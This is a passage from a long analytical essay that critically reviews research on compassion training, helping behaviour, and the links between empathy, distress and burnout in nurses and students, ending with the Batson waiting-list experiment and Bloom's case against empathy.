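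The other players were really computer-controlled. Each round had a new one, so nobody could help in the hope of a later favour.

Fifty-nine women played the game before training and again two to five days after it. Twenty-seven took a six-hour compassion course, and the other 32 took a course in memorising lists. Helping rose in the compassion group but did not reliably change in the memory group. Mood improved in both groups, so a better mood doesn't explain the difference.

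The evidence is thin, though. The difference between the groups is only just statistically significant. The rise within the compassion group is significant only because the researchers tested for a change in one direction. Chance would produce a change that large, in either direction, about 8 times in 100. The women also joined whichever course had a place at a time that suited them, so the groups may have differed from the start.

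Each woman also divided points worth money between herself and a stranger who had none. Compassion training did not change how much the women gave. Leiberg and colleagues suggest that people share in this game mainly because they think it is fair, and the most common gift was indeed half. They think compassion affects how people help someone in trouble more than it affects their sense of fairness. This reading of the negative result is plausible, but also convenient.

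Richard Davidson's laboratory in Wisconsin randomly assigned people to training and used a different game. In *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering* (Weng, Fox and colleagues, 2013), participants watched one player, who had $10, give $1 to another player, who had nothing. Each participant had $5 and could spend any part of it. For every dollar a participant spent, the first player had to give the second another $2, so spending $2 would leave both players with $5.

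For two weeks before the game, 20 participants practised compassion for 30 minutes a day, and 21 practised reappraising stressful events in their own lives. The compassion group spent more on the victim. Reappraisal is a useful comparison because it should reduce a person's own distress without increasing concern for anyone else. If reducing distress were enough to make people help, the two groups should have been equally generous.

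But participants played only once, after training, so compassion practice may have made people more generous, or two weeks of making themselves feel better may have made the other group less so. An untrained group would have helped to distinguish these possibilities. Weng and colleagues also dropped 15 of the 56 people who finished the study because those participants suspected that the other players weren't real. Excluding them was reasonable, but it removed more than a quarter of the sample after random assignment, so the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

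In this game, participants would do the same thing whether they wanted to help the victim or punish the unfair player. A later study from the same laboratory, *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior*, separated the two motives. Among 30 people, those trained in compassion spent an average of $1.14 to help the victim of an unfair offer, compared with $0.61 among those trained in reappraisal. When people could only pay to punish, there was no detectable difference between the groups. So the extra spending probably came from concern for the victim more than from anger, although the sums were small.

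A team at Northeastern University in Boston tested how people would act face to face. They sent participants to a waiting area with three chairs, two of which were already taken by actors. A minute after the participant sat down, a third actor arrived on crutches, wearing a walking boot. She winced, sighed and leaned against the wall, while the seated actors ignored her. The researchers counted participants as not helping if they had not offered her their chair within two minutes.

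Ten of the 20 people who had taken an eight-week meditation course gave up their seat, compared with 3 of the 19 still on the waiting list. The actors did not know who had taken the course. The test was fairly demanding because participants could have left the problem to the other two people in the room.

Each meditator had taken one of two courses. One taught compassion and included discussion of other people's suffering, while the other taught only mindfulness, which means steady, non-judgemental attention to the breath, the body and passing thoughts. Six of the 11 people in the compassion course gave up their seats, and so did 4 of the 9 in the mindfulness course. The groups were much too small to show that the courses work equally well, but the results give no sign that teaching compassion added anything.

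Dropout is another concern, because 26 of the 67 people who signed up left before the training period ended. If less considerate people were more likely to quit a weekly class than a waiting list, the remaining meditators would have been more helpful even without the training.

*Mindfulness and Compassion* (Lim, Condon and DeSteno, 2015) repeated the crutches test with a better comparison group. Participants used a phone app for three weeks to practice either mindfulness or thinking skills. About 37% of the mindfulness group offered the chair, compared with 14% of the other group. The mindfulness group was no better at reading other people's emotions, so improved perspective-taking probably doesn't explain the difference.

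Plain attention training seems to have had this effect, which is a little awkward for advocates of compassion training. One explanation is that people who aren't absorbed in their phones or worries notice the woman on crutches, and most people who notice her are already kind enough to stand up. Eisenberg's finding that concerned attention tended to go with offers of help would fit this explanation. Compassion exercises also train attention, so a trial that compares them only with a waiting list can't show whether the kind wishes matter.

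### A spray that "increases compassion"

Expectation, which the Zurich studies left uncontrolled, could also make people behave more kindly. Ashar and colleagues tested this with 57 adults in Colorado, using the charity stories and donation task from their earlier brain study. They assigned people at random to one of three daily routines for four weeks:

- 21 people followed a guided compassion meditation of about 20 minutes.
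- 18 people used a nasal spray labelled as oxytocin, and read information sheets explaining that this hormone increases compassion. The spray was salt water.
- 18 people did neither.

Everyone also listened to one of the charity stories each day. The study included the third group because hearing about the same people repeatedly might be enough to make listeners care about them.

The meditations changed every week. In the second week, for example, participants pictured the suffering person as a happy, innocent child. In the fourth, they practised *tong-len*, a Tibetan exercise in which they imagined breathing in the person's suffering as hot, smoky air and breathing out relief as cool, clean air. A recurring phrase, "soft front, strong back", was meant to help participants stay open to suffering without feeling overwhelmed.

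All but one of the people who used the placebo spray believed it contained oxytocin, and before they started, they expected nearly as large an increase in compassion as the meditators did.

The researchers combined the same kinds of ratings they used in their online study into a single score for feelings. The table shows the average scores and the average amount people offered per story.

| Daily routine | Feelings before | Feelings after | Donation before | Donation after |
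|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditation and story | 24.99 | 27.08 | $17.90 | $19.62 |
| Placebo spray and story | 25.65 | 25.56 | $24.97 | $20.74 |
| Story only | 26.21 | 24.58 | $25.63 | $19.18 |

Feelings changed more favourably in the meditation group than in the other two, by 1.17 standard deviations compared with the story-only group and 0.69 compared with the placebo group. Expectation therefore seems to explain part of the benefit but not all of it.

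The score reflects more than compassion, however. Distress had predicted larger gifts in the team's earlier online study, so a listener who became more upset would also score higher. Blaming the sufferer less raised the score too. The meditators had spent a week picturing sufferers as blameless children, so some of their improvement may show only that they had learned to see sufferers as blameless.

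Donations are harder to interpret. The change in donations per story was $8.17 higher for the meditators than for the story-only group, a significant difference, but mostly because the story-only group gave less than before. The meditators' own increase of $1.72 could easily be due to chance. Compared with the placebo group, the difference was $5.95 in the meditators' favour, with a plausible range from $2.33 in the placebo group's favour to $14.23 in the meditators' favour.

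The starting amounts make even the significant result doubtful. By chance, the meditators began about $7 below the other two groups. Groups that start unusually low or high tend to move closer to the average when researchers measure them again. At the end of the trial, all three groups were offering between $19 and $21. This fits the University of Colorado Boulder's report that the meditators did not donate significantly more than either control group, even though the change from the start did differ.

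The fall in the story-only group may have happened because repeated exposure dulled people's response to suffering, as the university's account suggests. People may also have become less willing to give when they heard the same 24 appeals again. If exposure does reduce compassion, meditation may have done more to prevent that decline than to make people generous, but the trial was too small to show this.

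In the scanner, the medial orbitofrontal cortex responded more strongly to the stories after meditation than after the story-only routine. The researchers had asked the meditators not to meditate while they listened, so the change may have carried over into ordinary listening. Meditators whose response in this region increased more also tended to report a larger change in feelings (a correlation of 0.50), but they did not give significantly more.

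Meditation had a weaker advantage over the placebo. The difference in the orbitofrontal cortex appeared only when the researchers used a lenient threshold that did not correct for the number of brain locations they tested. Ashar and colleagues estimate that a trial would need 45 people per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size, more than twice as many as they had.

The spray also took much less time than the meditation, about 2 minutes a day including the story. The meditators completed fewer days (about 21 of 28, compared with 27 for the spray group), but if they finished each session, they spent roughly seven hours in total and the spray group less than one. People who have put in seven hours may feel more committed to becoming compassionate, whatever the exercise contains. The staff who ran the second test also knew which routine each person had followed and could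 have unintentionally encouraged the meditators. A better placebo would be a daily 20-minute exercise that sounds just as likely to increase compassion.

### Nine months of practice

Four weeks with an app may be too short. In the ReSource project, which Singer led in Germany, people practised for up to nine months. *Functional and microstructural plasticity following social and interoceptive mental training* (Valk, Kanske and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's design. Of 332 adults aged 20 to 55, 161 took three modules of three months each, with weekly group sessions and daily exercises at home. All 161 began with Presence, which trains attention to the breath and body. Half then took Affect, which trains care and compassion, followed by Perspective, which trains people to observe their own thoughts and work out what others are thinking. The other half took these two modules in reverse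 order. Another 81 people took only Affect, and 90 took the tests without any training.

This design addresses some problems with the smaller trials. People taking Perspective, like those taking Affect, had a teacher, a group and a daily exercise, and probably expected to benefit. If they improve less on some measure than people taking Affect, those shared features are unlikely to be the reason.

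The table shows the main differences between the modules.

| Module | Skill that improved most | Where the cortex became thicker | Cortisol response to stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Attention | Prefrontal areas | No clear change |
| Affect | Compassion | Frontal areas and insula | Lower |
| Perspective | Perspective-taking, on some measures | Inferior frontal and lateral temporal areas | Lower |

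*Differential benefits of mental training types* reports the results for skills, which support the idea that compassion and perspective-taking are different abilities that need different practice. But the study again used ratings to measure compassion. Participants watched short videos of people talking about their lives and rated how much compassion they felt. Singer lists this among the behavioural changes, although the ratings don't measure whether participants helped anyone.

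Anne Böckler and colleagues (2018) used both behavioural measures and questionnaires to study generosity in the project. According to the review *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior*, training in loving-kindness increased altruistic behaviour but not behaviour that follows social norms such as fairness. The Zurich treasure hunt and the Wisconsin punishment game gave similar results. In all three studies, compassion practice seemed to affect helping a person in need more than enforcing or following rules. I would be wary of drawing a firm line between altruism and norms, since many acts of helping involve both.

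The changes in brain structure also differed between modules. Besides thickness, Valk and colleagues measured a tissue property that varies with the amount of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres. After Affect, the scans suggested more myelin in the middle and deep layers of the cortex, especially in frontal areas, and in the right insula. The way brain regions worked together at rest changed after Presence and Perspective but not after Affect.

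The change in the insula is further evidence that compassion and empathy overlap in the brain. A change in tissue after three months of kindness exercises shows that the practice had an effect, but it can't show that anyone became kinder.

Veronika Engert and colleagues (2017) gave 313 of the participants a standard stress test, in which people speak and do mental arithmetic in front of unresponsive judges. All three modules reduced the stress that people reported, but only Affect and Perspective reduced the release of the stress hormone cortisol, by up to 51%. Lara Puhlmann and colleagues (2021) later measured cortisol in hair, where it builds up over months, and found that it fell whichever modules people had taken. These results are good news for the people who practised, but they don't directly show whether those people helped anyone else.

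Affect and Perspective also included a daily exercise with a partner. In the Affect version, one person describes a difficult moment from the day and one that made them grateful while the other listens without replying, and then they swap. Bethany Kok and Singer (2017) found that participants felt closer to their partners over time and told them more about themselves, even though the partners changed. This may be part of why those two modules reduced participants' cortisol when they faced judges, since they had practised speaking openly to someone who didn't respond.

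In the CovSocial project, Singer's group later compared ten weeks of partner exercises with ten weeks of solitary mindfulness, both through an app. Singer presents partner practice mainly as a remedy for loneliness and social division. Feeling close to a practice partner is different from helping a stranger, so a trial of partner practice would need to measure both.

### What people report and what they do

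Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018), in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, pooled randomised trials of meditation in healthy adults. Meditation increased compassion and empathy overall, but had no clear effect on aggression, prejudice or feeling connected to others. Compassion increased only when the comparison group did nothing, and only when the meditation teacher had co-authored the study.

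The first Boston crutches study compared meditators with people on a waiting list, and one of its authors taught the classes. Its result may still be right, because the actors didn't know who had meditated, and the later study, which used an app instead of weekly classes, found a similar effect against an active control group. But an enthusiastic teacher who knows what the researchers hope to find could influence participants in ways that have little to do with meditation.

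*A systematic review of the effects of meditation on empathy* (Luberto, Shinday and colleagues, 2017) covered 26 randomised trials and reached a more hopeful conclusion. In the full paper, published a year later, the average effect was 0.40 standard deviations on what people reported and 0.45 on what researchers observed. It's encouraging that the effect on behaviour was no smaller. However, 15 of the 26 trials compared meditation with a waiting list or no treatment, a comparison that Kreplin and colleagues had found too generous.

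Even self-reports don't always favour kindness training when the comparison group also learns something useful. Zeng and colleagues describe a study of 107 trainee counsellors, some of whom took six weeks of loving-kindness meditation while others learned interpersonal skills. The meditators gained more in perspective-taking. Their empathic concern also rose, but not significantly more than the other group's, and their personal distress did not change.

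Zeng and colleagues also mention a group whose members discussed loving-kindness without meditating and changed their attitudes towards themselves. Some of the effects that researchers credit to meditation may therefore come from talking about kindness with other people. A trial could test this by giving both groups the same discussions and only one of them the meditation.

### A trial with 876 adolescents

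The largest recent trial has a good comparison group and a long follow-up, but it relies entirely on questionnaires. In *Longitudinal effects of compassion training on emotion regulation and prosocial moral development*, Sun (2026) randomly assigned 34 classes in four Chinese secondary schools to compassion or relaxation training. Both groups had eight weekly 45-minute lessons and 10 to 15 minutes of daily homework. The same four instructors taught both courses, and both groups reported practicing almost the same amount.

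Students in the compassion classes learned to name emotions, speak kindly to themselves and see a conflict from both sides. They then practised concern for people they knew and for strangers. Students in the relaxation classes learned breathing exercises, muscle relaxation and calming imagery.

Sun measured "prosocial moral development" with questions about helping others, moral reasoning and how important being moral was to the students. The compassion group's advantage was 0.44 standard deviations straight after the course, 0.38 after three months and 0.28 after a year. Its advantage in managing emotions shrank similarly, from 0.49 to 0.32.

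The compassion course came close to teaching students the answers to the moral reasoning questions, which makes its year-long effect less impressive, even against an active control group. In the seventh week, students discussed moral dilemmas and weighed other people's needs against the cost of helping. Their answers to the moral reasoning questions then scored higher if they gave reasons based on needs or values rather than self-interest. Students who had spent eight weeks on breathing exercises had no such preparation. The emotion questionnaire is also hard to interpret because it measures both how often students reinterpret a situation and how often they hide their feelings, and hiding feelings more often is not obviously an improvement. Sun does not explain how the two measures were combined into a single score.

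Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. In Sun's main analysis, the relaxation group improved by 1.20 points in managing emotions during the course, but in a second analysis of the same students it improved by only 0.18. The compassion group's advantage at the end of the course was similar in both analyses, at 3.4 and 3.3 points, but over the next year it shrank by about 1.2 points in the first and 0.2 in the second. The size of the lasting effect is also uncertain because only 522 of the 876 students completed the final assessment.

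School programmes in general warrant some caution. Sun cites a trial of mindfulness lessons with 8,376 students in 84 schools, which found that after a year the lessons had worked no better than the schools' usual provision. Mindfulness lessons differ from compassion lessons, but they too had looked promising in small early studies.

Sun recommends that future trials observe behaviour and ask classmates and teachers about it. A version of the crutches test would be one way to observe it. If half of the compassion group and 35% of the relaxation group gave up their seats, a trial would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Because classmates tend to resemble each other, a trial in schools would need about 290 in each group. The Boston team had 20 meditators and 19 people on a waiting list. Sun had about 420 students in each group at the end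 of the course, which would have been enough.

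## Burnout among nurses and medical students

Most of the helping trials tested whether people would help someone they had just met, but a nurse on a burns ward meets people in pain on every shift. After some years she may burn out, which means that she is exhausted, feels detached from her patients and no longer thinks she achieves much. In Singer and Klimecki's model, empathic distress contributes to burnout and compassion helps to prevent it. This is nearly the opposite of the common assumption that people burn out because they care too much.

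### Where "compassion fatigue" came from

Carla Joinson brought the phrase "compassion fatigue" into nursing in a 1992 article. According to *Breaking the taboo*, a study of eight Swedish clinical psychologists, she interviewed a crisis counsellor who thought burnout in carers differed from burnout in other workers. Joinson argued that nurses often see themselves as nurturers, so their patients' suffering affects them more and they are more likely to sacrifice their own well-being.

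Joinson did not define the term closely. According to the review *Compassion fatigue in helping professions*, the trauma researcher Charles Figley later adopted it and wrote of a "cost of caring", in which someone who listens to clients' stories of fear and pain comes to feel the same fear and pain.

*Kindergarten teachers' compassion fatigue* describes Figley's model, which begins with a carer who often sees suffering, is able to empathise and wants to help. Each empathic response uses up some of her limited energy. Together with other strains, this eventually leaves her unable to respond. If the model is right, the most caring people should be at the greatest risk.

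Later definitions made this harder to test. *The development of the Compassion Satisfaction and Compassion Fatigue scale* explains that another researcher, Stamm, divided compassion fatigue into burnout and secondary traumatic stress, which includes fear, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts after exposure to traumatic events. Because this definition includes burnout, a nurse exhausted by bad rotas could score high for compassion fatigue even if compassion did not contribute to the exhaustion.

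### The case for a new name

In *Empathic Distress Fatigue Rather Than Compassion Fatigue?*, Klimecki-Lenz and Singer (2011) proposed replacing the term "compassion fatigue" with "empathic distress fatigue", which they thought better explained why carers withdraw and burn out. (Klimecki-Lenz is the Olga Klimecki of the Zurich studies.) They based the proposal on earlier work in psychology and neuroscience, since the Zurich training results had not yet appeared. By 2025 Singer could also cite the training studies. She called "compassion fatigue" a misnomer because compassion fosters resilience, and she attributed high burnout rates in health care and education partly to empathic distress.

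*Sustainable Compassion Training* keeps both terms but reserves "compassion fatigue" for a carer's loss of motivation to care, often after repeated empathic distress, secondary trauma or too many cases in which she could do little to help. A nurse who no longer minds what happens to her patients has lost her compassion, whatever the cause, and "compassion fatigue" is a reasonable name for that loss as long as nobody takes it to mean that compassion caused it.

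The dispute over causes is easier to test than the dispute over terminology. If distress wears people out and compassion doesn't, burnout should be more common among clinicians prone to distress, but not among those who feel a lot of concern for others. Singer's claim about resilience implies that concerned clinicians should burn out less, while Figley's model implies that they should burn out more.

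### Twenty-nine studies of nurses

*Impact of Subdomains of Affective and Cognitive Empathy on Burnout Syndrome* (Maximiano‐Barreto, Raminelli and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 studies of nurses, more than half of them from Asia. About 87% of the nurses were women. The researchers expected both concern and distress to be associated with more burnout, so they did not set out to confirm Singer's view.

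The table shows the main results. To give a sense of their size, the last column imagines picking two nurses at random and asks how often the one with the higher score would also be the more burned out. If the two things were unrelated, the answer would be 50%. (The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve.)

| Questionnaire score | Studies | Correlation with burnout (95% interval) | Higher scorer is more burned out |
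|---|---|---|---|
| Personal distress | 6 | 0.30 (0.22 to 0.38) | 60% |
| Empathic concern | 8 | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.03) | 47% |
| Perspective-taking | 7 | −0.21 (−0.32 to −0.08) | 43% |
| Global empathy | 20 | −0.15 (−0.29 to −0.01) | 45% |

A correlation of 0.30 means that personal distress accounts for about 9% of the variation in burnout. That is far too little to predict which nurses will burn out, but a link of this size could still matter across a health service.

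As predicted, burnout rises with distress but not with concern. The intervals for the two associations don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The results count against Figley's model because they make it unlikely that nurses who feel more concern are more burned out on average. They don't establish that concern protects nurses from burnout, because the interval for concern includes zero.

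These figures are averages of studies whose results varied a good deal, especially for concern and global empathy. The table of studies also contains an error. Maximiano‐Barreto and colleagues describe one study as about mental health nurses, but list it with the details of a different study, of 186 emergency nurses in China. Their total of 11,971 nurses therefore counts those 186 twice. If the pooled analysis also used 186 for the mental health study, it gave that study the wrong weight, though this probably wouldn't change the overall pattern.

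The global scores are the least informative. The studies used 14 different empathy questionnaires, and some of these mainly measure whether nurses try to understand their patients. A link between higher scores on these and lower burnout isn't evidence that sharing patients' pain is harmless. The personal distress and concern scores don't measure shared feeling either, so the nurse studies can't test whether affective empathy itself leads to burnout.

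The closest evidence concerns emotional contagion, which means absorbing other people's moods. Martingano, Stosic and Konrath (2023), in *Correcting the Record about Burnout and Empathy*, pooled 71 studies and found that contagion was associated with more burnout, while concern and perspective-taking were associated with less. UW-Green Bay's *Psychology Professor Publishes New Study on Empathy and Burnout* describes the version published in December 2025, which covered more than 20,000 people and found the same pattern inside and outside health care. Contagion differs from affective empathy, in which a person knowingly shares another's feelings, so these findings don't show that sharing a patient's pain in this way is harmful.

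Findings from individual studies of other professions are mostly consistent for distress but mixed for concern. *Understanding the Links between Inferring Mental States, Empathy, and Burnout* summarises research in which distress predicted all three parts of burnout in social workers and medical students. Concern was unrelated to burnout in the social workers but was associated with less burnout in the students. In *To be or not to be empathic*, a survey of 294 French general practitioners, doctors with above-average concern had 43% lower odds of burnout, though the true reduction could plausibly be as small as 2%.

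One study clearly contradicts these findings. *Experiences of burnout, anxiety, and empathy among health profession students* surveyed students at Qatar University during the COVID-19 pandemic. The more exhausted students scored higher on both distress and concern, by almost the same amount. Students with more concern also felt more effective in their work. Caring a lot may therefore be both tiring and rewarding in some circumstances. A single burnout score would hide this because the two effects partly cancel out.

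### Exhausted or detached

Another reason to separate the three parts of burnout is that one of them, detachment, is close to the opposite of concern for patients. The questions therefore almost guarantee some negative correlation between concern and total burnout. If caring wears people out, the effect should appear in the exhaustion scores.

In *The association between empathy and burnout in medical students*, Cairns, Isham and Zachariae (2024) pooled 21 studies with 27,129 students and analysed the parts of empathy separately. They found an overall correlation of −0.15 between empathy and burnout. Maximiano‐Barreto and colleagues list this review among those that disagree with their own result for global empathy, but both correlations are −0.15.

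Here are the correlations for each part of burnout.

| Part of burnout | Perspective-taking and similar measures | "Affective empathy" |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | −0.10 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Detachment | −0.15 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Sense of accomplishment | +0.21 | +0.10 (not significant) |

Cairns and colleagues mostly measured "affective empathy" with the empathic concern scale, so the right-hand column is mainly about compassion. Because they did not analyse personal distress separately, their review can test only half of the prediction.

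The evidence supports that half, since the correlation between concern and exhaustion was almost exactly zero. A further analysis favoured no link over some link by about ten to one. An earlier meta-analysis of doctors and nurses, which Cairns and colleagues summarise, also found no link between concern and exhaustion, but it did find that more concerned clinicians were less detached and felt that they achieved more.

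In these surveys, clinicians who feel concern for their patients appear about as tired as everyone else. This is reassuring for anyone worried that caring about patients will exhaust them, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that compassion builds resilience. These clinicians may find the work more worthwhile, or the questionnaires may be measuring the same attitude twice.

Low burnout was linked more clearly to perspective-taking than to compassion in both the nurses and the students. For the students, most of the link with perspective-taking came from the sense of accomplishment. Cairns and colleagues suggest that students who understand their patients build rapport, plan suitable care and do well in communication exams, which could make them feel competent. Causation could also run the other way, since it is easier to think about a patient's point of view when the job is going well.

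The review probably misses a lot of relevant data. Cairns and colleagues included 21 papers and excluded 25 at the final stage, about 17 of them because the authors did not answer a request for more data.

### Does distress cause the burnout?

Maximiano‐Barreto and colleagues write that higher distress leads to higher burnout. Their data can't show this, because 28 of the 29 studies were cross-sectional, meaning they measured each person only once. Burnout could just as well lead to distress. A nurse who has slept badly for months and dreads going to work will probably find it harder to stay calm when a patient cries out. If so, distress would be a symptom of burnout, and teaching her to manage the distress might make her feel better without removing its cause.

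Personal distress and burnout could also share a cause, such as general anxiety. The personal distress scale mostly reflects how easily people panic under pressure, so anxious people would presumably score high on it. They would also find a hospital ward tiring for reasons unrelated to patients' pain, such as the fear of making a mistake. As a hypothetical example, if anxiety correlated at 0.55 with both the distress score and burnout, it would produce a correlation of about 0.30 between the two (0.55 × 0.55) even if distress had no effect on burnout.

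Nurses who scored higher on the fantasy scale, whose items are about fiction, were also more burned out, with a correlation of 0.15. Maximiano‐Barreto and colleagues suggest that these nurses imagine themselves in their patients' situations. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that emotional people agree with emotional statements of all kinds, including statements about exhaustion. If this explains the result for fantasy, it probably explains part of the result for distress too.

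It wouldn't so easily explain the difference between distress and concern, because the concern items are also emotional, and nurses who agreed with them were no more burned out. So burnout goes with being easily upset rather than with being tender-hearted. It is still unclear whether burned-out nurses are more easily upset by other people's suffering or by pressure in general. To find out, researchers would have to measure anxiety as well and use a distress questionnaire that asks only about reactions to someone else's pain. In 17 of the 29 existing studies, the researchers reported no way of dealing even with differences in age, experience, gender or marital status.

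These surveys also reach only people who are still working or studying. If the most compassionate nurses burned out and resigned, a survey of the remaining staff would find no link between compassion and burnout. The surveys also miss students and nurses who don't reply. In one of the medical student studies, only 12% replied. Cairns and colleagues found that empathy went with low burnout more strongly in studies where more students replied, so missing replies may be hiding part of this link rather than creating it. But response rates don't account for people who have already left.

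### Nurses who can't give the care they want to give

Differences in temperament are probably a small part of why nurses burn out. Maximiano‐Barreto and colleagues cite one pooled estimate that 11% of nurses had burnout and another of 45% during the pandemic. Researchers measure burnout in such different ways that the size of the rise is unreliable. Even so, nurses' working conditions changed during the pandemic, but they surely did not become far more prone to empathic distress within a year or two. Cairns and colleagues likewise suspect that exhaustion depends more on workload and lack of sleep than on empathy.

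Working conditions and caring may also interact. For *Empathy as a Conditional Resource* (2026), Yoshikawa, Sukigara and colleagues surveyed 412 hospital nurses in Japan in July 2025 about empathy, burnout, thoughts of leaving and four kinds of moral distress. Clinicians feel moral distress when they know the right thing to do but can't do it. A nurse might know that her patient needs someone to sit with him, but have eleven other patients waiting. One kind, system-level moral distress, comes from problems such as poor staffing.

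More empathic nurses were less burned out (a correlation of −0.21), while nurses with more moral distress were more burned out (0.38). But the more empathic nurses also reported slightly more system-level moral distress. Yoshikawa and colleagues therefore split the link between empathy and burnout into separate paths:

1. A nurse who scored one standard deviation higher on empathy reported 0.18 standard deviations more system-level moral distress.
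2. Each standard deviation of that distress went with 0.36 standard deviations more burnout, with empathy and the other kinds of moral distress held constant.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 0.06 standard deviations more burnout by this path.
4. With all four kinds of moral distress held constant, the more empathic nurse had 0.26 standard deviations less burnout.

The harmful path is therefore about a quarter as large as the favourable one, and empathic nurses do better overall. The harmful path might almost disappear on a ward with enough staff and be larger on a very short-staffed one, but this is a guess because the survey didn't compare wards.

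Neither name fits moral distress neatly. A nurse in moral distress wants to help her patient and can't, whereas empathic distress, as Singer describes it, makes people want to get away from the person who is suffering. In that sense the nurse's distress comes from her compassion, and Joinson's phrase, "compassion fatigue", fits her fairly well. The women in the Zurich studies also watched people they could not help, but only for a few seconds at a time, and nobody expected them to do anything. A nurse who goes home knowing that a patient waited two hours for painkillers was responsible for his care.

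The study has much the same limits as the others. The nurses were surveyed only once, so "path" describes a pattern of correlations, not an observed sequence. They were volunteers from a commercial survey panel. The empathy questionnaire, the Jefferson Scale, mainly measures how much nurses value understanding their patients, so the result is closer to the findings on perspective-taking than to those on compassion.

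Burned-out nurses were more likely to have thought about leaving their jobs, and this link was stronger among the more empathic ones. If these nurses do leave, surveys of working nurses will increasingly miss people who were both empathic and burned out, making empathy look more protective against burnout than it is.

### Compassion and well-being outside hospitals

Burnout is only one measure of how people are doing. *Compassion for others and well-being* (Zhuniq, Winter and Aguilar-Raab, 2025) pooled 37 studies of 16,013 adults and found that people with more compassion for others reported higher well-being, with a correlation of about 0.26. The participants were not specifically clinicians, but the result helps show what kind of benefit might be plausible.

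The link between compassion and psychological well-being, which includes purpose in life, personal growth and good relationships, was about 0.30. The link between compassion and having fewer negative feelings was only about 0.1. This closely matches the first Zurich training study, where only positive feelings changed. It also matches the surveys of doctors and nurses, where concern was associated with a sense of achievement but not with less exhaustion. Compassionate people seem to find more in life worthwhile, but to feel bad nearly as often as others do.

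Zhuniq and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of causation is uncertain here too. Someone who is happy and has close friends may have more attention to spare for other people's troubles.

### Teaching compassion to clinicians

Singer recommends training that helps people move from empathic distress to compassion, and some health services have taken up the idea. *Using positive deviance to enhance HIV care retention in South Africa* describes a programme for clinic staff that includes two sessions of compassion training, with reminders at monthly meetings. The trainers teach staff that empathy can lead to distress and that compassion protects against it.

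That is much more confident than the evidence allows. The surveys suggest that clinicians who are prone to concern are no more exhausted than others. They don't show that a clinician who *becomes* more compassionate will be less exhausted, and their evidence on affective empathy is too limited to justify warning staff against it. *Sustainable Compassion Training* points out that carers who suppress shared feelings may become less sensitive to what patients are going through, and may harm their own health and relationships. A nurse who takes the lesson too literally could become detached, which the course was meant to prevent.

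Such a course is also harder to evaluate because the trainers tell participants that compassion can improve their well-being. If participants later report less burnout, the cause could be compassion or the expectation of feeling better. The comparison group would need to expect just as much benefit, as in the Colorado trial with the fake oxytocin spray.

In five studies gathered by Zhuniq and colleagues, well-being rose by 0.45 standard deviations after people practised compassion. But the figure compares people only with their own earlier scores, even where a study had a control group, because too few studies reported the data needed to compare groups. So it's unclear how much of the rise the training caused. People often sign up for a course when they are having a bad time, and many would have felt better some weeks later anyway.

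In the trial with trainee counsellors, which had a better comparison group and is closer to clinical work, loving-kindness meditation left personal distress unchanged. Singer's account, however, implies that compassion training should prevent burnout largely by stopping people from getting stuck in distress. If distress doesn't fall, any benefit would have to come another way, perhaps by making the work feel more worthwhile. But the meditation course was short, and the distress scale is a poor measure of reactions to clients' suffering, so the trial may have missed a real change.

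The ReSource project's results on stress are more encouraging, but perspective-taking practice lowered the cortisol response as well as compassion practice did. Perspective-taking also has the more consistent link with low burnout among nurses and medical students, so researchers should compare the two practices in a hospital trial instead of assuming that compassion produces the benefit.

Such a trial should measure exhaustion, detachment and accomplishment separately, follow nurses who resign as well as those who stay, and record how many patients each nurse looks after. It should also measure moral distress, because if training makes nurses care more about their patients while the ward remains short of staff, they may become more aware of the care they are failing to give. A course that helped nurses on a well-staffed ward could therefore have little benefit on a short-staffed one, or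 even make some nurses there more likely to leave.

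## A child on a waiting list: the argument against empathy as a moral guide

A nurse who has twelve patients and time for eight must decide who waits. If she keeps picturing one man's face, she may go to him first, even though another patient is in worse pain. In 1995 Batson and three colleagues published an experiment on this kind of choice, and critics of empathy have cited it ever since.

Prospect's *Against Empathy*, a review of a book by the psychologist Paul Bloom, describes an experiment in which participants learned about Sheri Summers, a bright and brave ten-year-old with a fatal disease. Sheri was on a waiting list for treatment that would ease her pain but couldn't save her. Participants could leave the list alone or move her to the front, which would make children with greater medical need wait longer. Before participants decided, the experimenters asked some of them to stay objective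 and others to imagine how Sheri felt.

About three-quarters of those who imagined the girl's feelings moved her up the waiting list, compared with only about a third of those who stayed objective, according to *Feeling No Pain*, another review of Bloom's book, in The American Scholar.

In a companion experiment, students acted as supervisors and assigned other participants to tasks. Students who felt for one of these people tended to favour that person, yet they agreed with the other students that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Apparently their feelings hadn't changed their idea of fairness, but they wanted to help this person more than they wanted to be fair.

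The experimenters asked the comparison group in the Sheri experiment to be objective. Bloom (2016), in *Against Empathy*, a talk about his book of the same name, describes this group as if they had simply heard the facts, and concludes that most people would leave the list alone. But pooled results from experiments with similar instructions suggest that trying to be objective lowers people's concern, while imagining someone's feelings does little to raise it above its usual level. Many people given no instructions might therefore have moved Sheri up too. If so, the groups differed more because objectivity reduced concern than because empathy increased it. That hardly helps the defenders of empathy, because it would make favouritism the normal response.

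### The case made by Prinz and Bloom

Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz both define empathy as feeling what you think another person is feeling, which is close to affective empathy. They think sharing people's feelings is a bad way to decide whom to be kind to, though neither objects to kindness.

Critics of empathy begin by arguing that moral judgement doesn't depend on it. Bloom says people think it wrong to cheat on their taxes or throw rubbish out of a car window, even though they can't point to anyone who suffers from it. So people must have other ways of telling right from wrong, and these can conflict with empathy, as they did in Sheri's case.

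When they do conflict, Bloom thinks empathy is usually the worse guide. He compares it to a spotlight, because it picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. Natalee Holloway, a young American, disappeared on holiday in Aruba in 2005. The psychologist Paul Slovic noticed that American television networks gave her 18 times as much coverage as the crisis in Darfur, which killed tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people. Mass shootings account for about 0.1% of murders in the United States, but Americans tend to think of them as a huge problem.

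These examples show that public attention isn't proportional to the amount of suffering, but things other than empathy could explain that. A disappearance is a mystery with fresh news every day, and parents who hear about a school shooting may fear for their own children.

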